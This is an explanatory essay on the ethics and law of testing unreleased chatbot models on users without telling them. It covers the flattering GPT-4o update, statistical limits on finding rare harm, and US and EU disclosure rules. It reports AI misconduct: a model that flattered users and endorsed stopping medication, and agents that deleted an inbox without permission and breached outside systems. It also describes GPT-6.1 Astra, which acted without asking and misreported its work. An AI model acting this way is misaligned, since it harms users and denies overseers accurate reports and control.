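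To check this, Dietvorst and colleagues needed to know how each person would have rated both policies, but Meyer's participants had each rated only one option. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios and found a correlation of 0.33 between a person's two ratings. They then used that correlation to pair ratings from the original data. The experiments' average rating was 3.48, and the average of the lower rating in each pair was 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 would raise the 3.44 only to 3.51.

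The aversion remained in the other two scenarios, the hospital director's and one about a doctor who tests two blood pressure drugs on his patients. Dietvorst and colleagues thought the descriptions of these experiments gave people extra reasons to object. The director seemed to withhold a possibly life-saving measure from some patients for no reason. The doctor seemed unsure how to treat people, and might have been running a medical trial without oversight. The doctor's case resembles a model test, because announcing the test would reveal that the company isn't yet sure the new model is better. Users who object to that uncertainty aren't necessarily under an illusion.

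Meyer's group did not accept that its analysis had a problem. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five new studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment comparing them, so there was no need to simulate pairs. Some people still objected to an experiment even though they approved of both policies.

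Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect with the original materials but, after testing six altered versions, concluded that it was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that those versions had changed too much, for example by asking people to judge several hospitals. The effect seems real in some situations, but researchers still disagree about how common it is.

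*Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, is the research closest to the chatbot cases. It reports six studies of changes to companies' policies. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted an experiment comparing them, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, though less strongly than to the policy itself. This would help explain why Facebook's attempt to make people sadder caused an outcry while thousands of page layout tests did not.

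It also fits subscribers' complaints in September 2025 that ChatGPT had switched them away from GPT-4o. They objected to the switch itself, and a company can't make an unpopular switch acceptable by calling it a test.

### When nobody knows whether the new model is acceptable

People in these surveys could judge each policy because the researchers described it to them, and a badge with safety reminders is fairly predictable. If the new policy is an unreleased model, its worst behaviour is unknown, so users who judge an experiment by its worst condition can't tell how bad that condition is. The company may also be running the test partly to find out whether users will accept the model.

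However, the company usually knows something from its earlier checks. If the main remaining question is whether users prefer shorter answers, most users would probably accept either version, and the findings of *Critical Condition* suggest that they would accept the test too. But if the remaining question is whether the model encourages delusions, few people would agree to help answer it without being told.

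A test of which model users prefer can also expose them to a model's flaws. In the GPT-4o test, users liked the model's flattery, which was also its flaw. A company can't promise that a preference test carries no other risk just because its earlier checks found nothing wrong. It can reasonably say the risk is low for a minor change to a familiar model, but it has less evidence for saying so about a new flagship.

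The displayed name is a separate matter. If another model answers, the name is wrong however good that model is, and the company knows this without running a test. Applying the standard from *Critical Condition* means asking whether customers would accept the same practice for everyone, permanently. Some would if the answers were good, but customers who chose a particular model because they had tested it on their own work would have good reason to object.

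Surveys cannot settle whether a company should ask users for consent. People may accept too much, especially if they underestimate a risk, and consent is meant to protect the minority who would refuse. Even if 95% of users were happy to receive an unreleased model, a silent test on a million accounts would include about 50,000 people who were not.

### What people want to know about later uses of their data

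Alzughbi and colleagues studied the narrower question of what makes people willing to join a research study in which they talk to a language model. Each of the 157 participants judged 12 imaginary studies from a pool of 864. The studies differed in seven ways, including the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would use it to train the model. On average, participants were willing to join 61% of the studies they judged, and anonymity affected their decisions most.

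People were less willing to take part if the researchers would not contact them again about later uses of their data. It made no significant difference whether the researchers would only inform them, let them opt out or ask them to opt in. Alzughbi and colleagues concluded that people want to hear about further uses but don't need to control them. With 157 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest difference. There was also an exception. When the data would be identifiable and would help improve the model's accuracy, people felt more comfortable and trusting if the researchers promised to ask permission rather than only inform them. This exception matters for chatbots because their users often have accounts in their own names.

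Some of the other results may encourage companies. People were more willing to take part if the researchers would use their data to personalise the model's answers. Overall, it made no significant difference whether OpenAI or the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, ran the model.

But all of these people were imagining studies that researchers had openly invited them to join, and none were asked to judge a study run without their knowledge. They were also paid survey-takers, who may be more relaxed about research than most people. The results suggest that a company should at least tell users about later uses of their conversations, but they are not evidence that users would accept being silently routed to an unreleased model.

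### People who never chose the model

Customers of an app built on a stealth model may know nothing about the model, although OpenRouter treats them as having accepted its agreement. The app's developer has direct contact with them and could easily add a notice. The app should also offer another model, since customers who object would otherwise have to stop using the app.

People whose details appear in a document that a user pastes into a chatbot are much harder to ask for consent. A manager who asks for a summary of a complaint may include the names of the employee who complained and several witnesses. A university faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when a man in Virginia opened a questionnaire that its study of twins had sent to his adult daughter and found questions about his own medical history. He complained to federal officials, who later suspended much of the university's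 research, partly because its review board had not considered whether relatives like him were also research subjects.

Requiring consent from everyone a prompt mentions would be unrealistic, and the same names would reach a released model without those people's consent. It makes more sense to consider the risk that the test adds. In silent routing, the same company gets the document either way, so the added risk comes mainly from how the new model handles it. With a stealth model, the document also goes to another company, which the manager can't identify. That is a good reason to keep other people's details away from stealth models, even if the manager is happy to share her own.

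Children need more protection than a clearer notice. In medical and psychological research, a parent normally gives permission and a child who is old enough also agrees. If 5% of a company's accounts belong to minors, a silent test on 100,000 randomly chosen accounts will include about 5,000 that belong to minors. Companies that estimate users' ages, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, could leave out accounts that probably belong to minors, though they would miss some. If minors will use the model after its release, the company has a reason to study how the model treats them, but with parents' permission and after testing it on adults.

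Employees often use whatever tool their employer buys. The employer accepts the contract, and an employee who dislikes it may have no practical way to refuse. Employers often change software without asking staff, so an employee has no special complaint about a slightly different coding assistant. An employee has a stronger complaint if the employer measures their output during the test, because a worse model could make them look less competent than a colleague who still has the old one.

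Companies can exclude such customers. In a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of three research groups. It excluded customers of its Team and Enterprise plans and of its API, and included Claude Code users only if they had opted in to the use of their data. The pilot used stored conversations and did not test a new model, but companies could presumably make the same exclusions when assigning models. Excluding API customers would also protect the people who use those customers' apps.

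### Free data for free access

Some critics object that users do valuable work for AI companies without pay. Arena, for example, sells evaluations based on visitors' votes. The usual reply is that visitors get free access to models that might otherwise cost money. They also bring their own questions, so they read the answers partly for their own benefit.

A large AI company could easily afford to pay voters. Alzughbi and colleagues paid their participants the equivalent of $15.44 an hour. At that rate, a voter would earn about 26 to 51 cents for a comparison that takes one or two minutes. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes for an unreleased model, which would cost about $260 to $510, and even 27 variants would cost less than $14,000. But paid voters would probably ask different questions, and some would rush, so payment might make the data less useful.

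Free access in exchange for data is fair to an adult who understands the trade and could easily go elsewhere. The choice is less clearly free when someone can't afford a subscription and the only good model available to them takes their data in return. Even then, a plainly worded offer, such as the one the WildChat researchers made, lets people decide whether the trade is worth it.

The reply doesn't work for silent tests in a paid product. A Codex subscriber already pays for access, so the company can't treat that access as compensation for taking part in a test. It could offer a discount or extra usage to subscribers who volunteer, but compensation doesn't remove the need to inform them. Drug companies pay healthy volunteers to take part in early trials and still have to explain the trial first.

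## What harm can an unreleased model do to the people who test it?

The best evidence of the risks comes from the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched after an A/B test and soon withdrew. The model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

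### How users' ratings led to flattery

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

A simplified example shows how an extra signal can change the result. Let *P* be an answer's score on the older signals, *T* its score for pleasing users, and *w* the weight of the new signal. The combined score is

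(1 − w) × P + w × T.

Suppose a frank answer has P = 0.8 and T = 0.4, while a flattering one has P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. The frank answer scores higher when w = 0.2, by 0.72 to 0.66, but raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.64, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described the same effect. It believed its changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked good by itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

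### The checks before launch

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI lists its usual checks in this order: stored test questions, expert spot checks (which it calls "vibe checks"), safety evaluations and a small A/B test.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch a model. Its safety evaluations covered answers about suicide and health but dealt mainly with people who misuse a model, whereas a sycophantic model can harm ordinary users by agreeing with them. OpenAI also measured deception and made-up facts, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a release. Sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged flattery, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

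The A/B test included a version that OpenAI staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the model slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

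The accounts also differ about when the warning came, though in both OpenAI launched the model despite it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after the A/B test, while OpenAI lists it before. If OpenAI's list is chronological, the company gave users a model that its own staff already doubted. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the warning came too late to protect those users, but early enough to stop the launch.

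### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

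By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, called GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The comparison group in the A/B test had probably been using GG, so OpenAI was comparing the newer model with one that was already fairly flattering.

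### Why the test results looked good

A product test usually protects users because a faulty version gets worse results and the company drops it, but HH got better results because of its fault. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both its training and its evaluation, so the test could not independently check the training. Return visits were a separate measure, but people may return to a chatbot that praises them just as they return to one that helps them.

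Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show this, but heavy use can also accompany distress. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use it more. Either way, a rise in use is poor evidence that users are doing well.

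When Meta rewarded a chatbot for getting heart reactions from users, its researchers measured helpfulness separately and saw it fall. OpenAI had no comparable measure of sycophancy in April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If HH had made someone in the test seriously unwell, OpenAI would probably not have noticed, so it would have had no reason to stop.

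### What harm is documented?

OpenAI gave test users a sycophantic model without first testing it for sycophancy. No public evidence shows that any of them came to serious harm. It is hard for anyone outside the company to find out whether any did, because OpenAI's account does not give the number of test users or the length of the test, and users in such a test would normally have had no way to tell which version had answered them.

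There is more evidence from after the launch, when users posted ChatGPT's answers online. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, collected some of them. ChatGPT reportedly endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. When another user wrote about having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A third user reported that after an hour, ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God. Some users were probably provoking the chatbot on purpose, and the reports don't show what anyone did afterwards. But the same answers could be dangerous to someone who is really ill.

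Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents have sued OpenAI.

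These cases are evidence that a chatbot on general release can be involved in serious harm, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not connect any of them with the HH test. The cases alone also can't show that ChatGPT caused each crisis, because some people would have become ill anyway. An unreleased model could plausibly do similar harm, and a company knows less about it than about a released one. However, such harm has not been documented among people in silent tests.

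Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told users, after the rollback, that they had received such answers. OpenAI's public posts reached people who follow the company's news. Someone who had used HH in the test could read those posts and still not know they had used the faulty model for longer than everyone else.

### Why small tests miss rare harm

Even a company that looks for the right harm may not find it in a small test. Suppose that it checks *n* conversations and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate of harmful conversations is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

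(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n × p ≈ 3, and the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

After 30,000 conversations without harm, the company still can't rule out a harm that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 conversations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If each had only one conversation a week, that rate would mean 80,000 harmful conversations a week.

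| Conversations checked, no harm found | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful conversations still possible in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

These limits hold only if the company recognises every harmful conversation it checks. If its software catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles, so finding no harm in 30,000 conversations rules out only rates above 1 in 5,000.

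The formula also treats each conversation as independent, although harm often depends on the person. If 1,000 people had 30 conversations each, the company has data from 30,000 conversations but only 1,000 people. For a harm that affects only certain people, the limit is closer to 3 in 1,000.

Some of the people in the New York Times investigation were caught up in delusional conversations for weeks or months. A ten-day test would end before a harm like that had fully developed, and each conversation might look harmless to a reviewer.

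### How many vulnerable people are in a test?

If a company tests a model on randomly chosen users, the proportion of them in crisis will be roughly the same as among all its users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI gave a new model to one million randomly chosen weekly users, they would therefore include about 700 people from the first group and 1,500 from the second, with some people in both.

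Users who have a crisis during a test would have been using ChatGPT anyway, and the figures do not mean that the chatbot made them ill. The test matters to them only if the new model treats them differently from the old one. To find out, a company has to compare the number of crises among users of the new model and users of the old one, because any group of a million users will have some.

This comparison is very weak when the groups are small. If two groups of a million each have 700 expected cases, their counts will typically differ by about 37 through chance alone, which is 5% of 700. Two groups of 10,000 each have seven expected cases, and their counts will typically differ by nearly four, which is more than half of seven. The last column of the table gives the approximate increase that a company would have a four-in-five chance of detecting if it had a comparison group of equal size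 and recognised every case.

| People given the new model | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Signs of suicidal planning | Detectable increase in signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | about 200% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 150 | about 50% |
| 1 million | 700 | 1,500 | about 15% |

No sample size lets the company reliably detect rare harms while exposing few vulnerable users. A test on 10,000 people exposes few vulnerable users, but it would probably miss a model that doubled the number of people with signs of psychosis. A test on a million would easily detect that increase, but only after perhaps 700 additional people had shown such signs.

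A company can still learn a good deal before involving any users. Researchers can write simulated conversations in which the user appears to be losing touch with reality, and run them on the new model. To expect a thousand such conversations from randomly chosen users, with one conversation each, a company would need about 1.4 million users. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI used simulated crises to examine GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It found a significant improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

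OpenAI's percentages may also leave out many people at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation and could make up 5% to 15% of the population. That would be 50,000 to 150,000 people in a test on a million. Most of them will never have a crisis, and their chats may give no sign that they are vulnerable. A company could exclude accounts with earlier signs of distress from a test, but it couldn't identify these people in advance.

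### When the model can act

A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent with access to files and accounts can do harm before anyone reads its answer. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission. He does not say this happened in a test of an unreleased model, but an unreleased model with the same access could make the same mistake.

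Long tasks multiply the opportunities for error. If an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one in the whole task is

1 − 0.9999^200,

or about 2%. A programmer who gave it one task every working day would have a harmful action about every ten weeks. The real chances vary between steps, but an error rate that would be acceptable in a single answer can be too high for an agent.

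Whether the user can undo the damage depends on the task. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit if they notice it, but nobody can reliably take back a sent email or a leaked password. A company could reduce the risk by testing a new model only on work in a sandbox, an environment where the model can't reach the user's other files or accounts.

A programmer may let a coding agent run commands without asking because the model has behaved well for months. If the company then silently routes the programmer's requests to an unreleased model, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-6.2 Astra, the new model gets the same access without the same track record. The programmer can't respond by being more careful because he or she doesn't know about the switch.

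An agent can also harm people who have never used it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent gained access to the web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the company's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems in an internal cybersecurity test.

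These breaches are documented harm from models under test, but they are not evidence about public testing, because the agents were working for OpenAI and not for ordinary users. The breaches show that even a company's internal test can affect outsiders, and that consent from an agent's user would not cover everyone the agent might harm.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found two faults of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The model was to follow GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex and handle harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release.

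The model would carry on with a task without asking the user, and it sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Pearl quotes. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

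Jain described a trade-off between these qualities. A lazy agent gives up when it meets an obstacle, such as a file it can't open. If developers train it to be more persistent, it may get around the obstacle in a way the user never approved. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, similarly said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

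There is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the faults appeared in internal testing. The news reports cited here don't mention outside users, but they don't rule out a small public test either. In 2025, OpenAI ran its safety checks before its A/B tests, and if it still does, a model that failed those checks should not have reached users. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe both "in the company" and when it ships them to users. A silent A/B test falls between these two cases, because members of the public are using a model that the company has not yet shipped.

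The faults would have mattered a great deal in such a test. If an agent falsely reports that it has fixed a bug, the user may give it a thumbs-up and discover the problem a week later. The company would then count a false report as a success, much as OpenAI counted HH's flattery. An agent that never stops to ask for permission may also complete more tasks and annoy people less, so it could score well until it does something disastrous. A company that tests agents on the public therefore needs to check what the agents did, for example by comparing their reports with the record of their commands.

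OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, also suggests that it had changed its standards since 2025. When it launched HH, it used its measurements of deception mainly to track progress. It later promised to treat deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

### The safety case for small tests

Meyer's argument that testing a change can be more ethical than imposing it on everyone is strong for a product as large as ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI launched HH. If a new model seriously harmed one additional person in every 100,000 each week, testing it on a million users for a week would harm about ten people, while releasing it to everyone for a week would harm about 5,000. But if the company launches the model regardless, as OpenAI did with HH, the test only exposes some people to the fault earlier.

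Real use can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI argues that its evaluations can't anticipate every problem and that public use helps it find the subtle ones. Test questions are usually short and don't include months of a real person's chats, but OpenAI found that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which some users in India had encountered before its public launch in 2023, made threats and declared its love for a journalist in extended conversations.

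HH is a weaker example of this argument than it first appears. Real use exposed the fault only after the general release, and a laboratory test for sycophancy already existed elsewhere. The small A/B test included real users but still missed the fault. One likely reason is that OpenAI measured the wrong things. Another may be that people in the test didn't know they had a new model. After the launch, users who had heard about the update could compare strange answers and recognise a pattern, whereas a single user in a silent test would have seen only an unusually agreeable chatbot. If this lack of knowledge mattered, telling people about a test could make it safer as well as fairer, though the far larger number of users after the launch must also have helped expose the fault.

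Some people in a test will be better off than those outside it. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A vulnerable person given GPT-5 a month early would probably have been safer than one still using GPT-4o. A company that delays such a model to ask everyone for consent leaves people with a more dangerous one in the meantime.

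But an ordinary preference test might have led OpenAI to reject GPT-5. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then, return visits counted against the safer model, though they had contributed to OpenAI's decision to launch a sycophantic one in April.

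## What do the law and disclosure rules require?

No American or European law appears to explicitly require a company to tell chatbot users when it tests an unreleased model on them. The Common Rule rarely covers companies, and no court appears to have decided how far Maryland's research law covers them. Other laws still apply, including new ones for AI developers, but many of the developers' duties begin only when a model reaches the public. A company that tests a model before announcing it can therefore argue that those duties have not begun.

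### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

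The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Whether a public test requires a report depends on this exclusion, but the statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts.

| | If the developer's purpose counts | If the outside user's purpose counts |
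|---|---|---|
| Battle mode on Arena | Not deployment, because the developer wants a rating | Probably not deployment, because voters knowingly compare models |
| Stealth model on OpenRouter | Unclear, because a preview can be both a test and a promotion | Probably deployment for people who use it for their own work |
| Silent routing | Probably not deployment if the test is short and limited | Deployment, because users don't know they are evaluating anything |

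A company would argue that its own purpose counts, since it is the one making the model available. The required contents of the report give this argument some support. They include a release date, which a model in an A/B test does not yet have, so the legislators may have assumed that deployment and release happen together.

But the exclusion also makes good sense as a rule for outside testers, such as a government institute that receives a model to look for dangers. A customer fixing a bug in her own software isn't evaluating the model in that sense. If the developer's purpose were enough, a company could call any preview an evaluation and delay its report for months while millions used the model. That would defeat much of the point of requiring a report by the time of deployment. No court appears to have decided between the two readings.

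Even if the developer's purpose counts, evaluation has to be the primary purpose. A company that silently routes a subscriber's request to a new model is both collecting test data and delivering a service the subscriber has paid for. The size of the test is some evidence of which purpose is primary. On a service that answers a billion requests a day, testing the model on one request in a thousand yields a million answers daily, about the minimum for each version in Meta's experiment with the hearts. A company that sent a fifth of its traffic to a new model for weeks would have to explain why it needed so much, although searching for rare harms could be a good reason.

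If a stealth model's listing mentions training, the anonymous company can fairly describe the preview as development. Ox Alpha's listing ruled out training, and according to *The Next Web*, the model was "positioned for coding, long-horizon agent work and production use". Production use means work for real customers, so the preview looks more like an ordinary deployment. *The Next Web* nevertheless considered a stealth launch a legitimate way to benchmark a model before announcing it.

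A test can also fall outside the reporting rule if the model is too small or is only a minor update. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers above the revenue threshold to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification requires a new report. A company testing a new version of an existing model therefore applies its own criteria, though the state can penalise it for not following them.

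If a public test did count as deployment, users would still have to find the report on the developer's website, because SB 53 does not require a notice in the product or anyone's consent. The report's risk summary would also leave out the harms that users are most likely to meet, because it covers only catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The flattering GPT-4o update would not qualify. But a report would reveal that the model exists, so a company that wants secrecy has a strong reason to rely on the exclusion.

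Some duties don't depend on deployment, so they cover unreleased models too. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but an agent that deletes a user's inbox would not meet the definition. Members of the public can also report incidents, although a person in a silent test would probably name the wrong model.

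Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A silent test on customers is hard to classify as internal use, because customers are outside the company. If the test doesn't count as deployment either, a model could be in public use without appearing in a transparency report or in these summaries.

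### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will not close this gap, because the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as California's law does, with the same exclusion. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

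The act covers only frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million even for repeat violations. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and users can't sue under the act.

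New York also requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This duty also applies during a secret test. The statement identifies the developer, its owners and every name under which it does business. The act does not require developers to list their models' code names, so the filing would not help a user find out who made a stealth model.

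The most useful difference between the two laws may be that New York's new office can make rules. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that New York's regulators can shape how the state applies the law, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. The New York office could perhaps clarify when an A/B test is an evaluation. California's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the review does not have to cover "deploy".

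Marketplaces and comparison sites have no duties under the New York law if they only host other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition of a frontier developer also depends on training the model. OpenRouter and Arena can therefore leave any report to the developer, whose identity users may not know.

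### When is a model on the EU market?

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions" (Article 2(8)). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the EU left this paragraph unchanged when it amended other parts in July 2026.

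Under the EU definition, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it. Offering a stealth model for free is therefore no defence, and neither is using a code name. Unlike California's law, the EU definition does not exclude supplying a model for evaluation. A company relying on the testing exemption must show that the test itself did not place the model on the market.

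It could point to the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which handing over a pre-production unit for testing does not place a product on the market. This fits Arena fairly well, because the developer supplies the model for a rating and can then withdraw it. But a Codex subscriber who gets an unreleased model isn't validating a prototype for the manufacturer. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory note before its articles) also treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system already available there. On that view, the exemption ends as soon as the developer silently routes a European customer's request to a new model.

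Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes later versions by the same developer. A/B testing an update to GPT-4o would therefore not place a new model on the market, but testing a flagship model with its own training run probably would.

The developer of a new general-purpose model must then prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, it must also assess and reduce serious risks. Most of this information goes to regulators and to other companies that build on the model. A company could meet all these requirements without telling users that a test is running, or avoid them by excluding European accounts from the test.

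The dispute over the exemption may soon reach a regulator. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have a better claim to the exemption than a company that tests on the public, because they had not supplied the agents to customers. If the Commission rejects the exemption even for internal tests, a company could hardly rely on it for an undisclosed test on subscribers.

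### A right to consent for a few tests

The AI Act contains a detailed consent rule for testing, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets into a university. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people can ask it about anything.

A company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before selling it must submit a plan to a national regulator. According to AI Act Explorer's *Article 60*, if the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more.

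The company must also obtain informed consent before anyone takes part. It must explain the test's nature and aims, any inconvenience and the expected duration (RGPD's *Article 61*). It must also tell people how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact for more information. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and request the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*).

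An undisclosed test could not meet these conditions. A stealth test might come closer, because the company can give its legal representative's contact details instead of its own. But OpenRouter's perpetual licence to users' content would be hard to reconcile with a right to permanent deletion.

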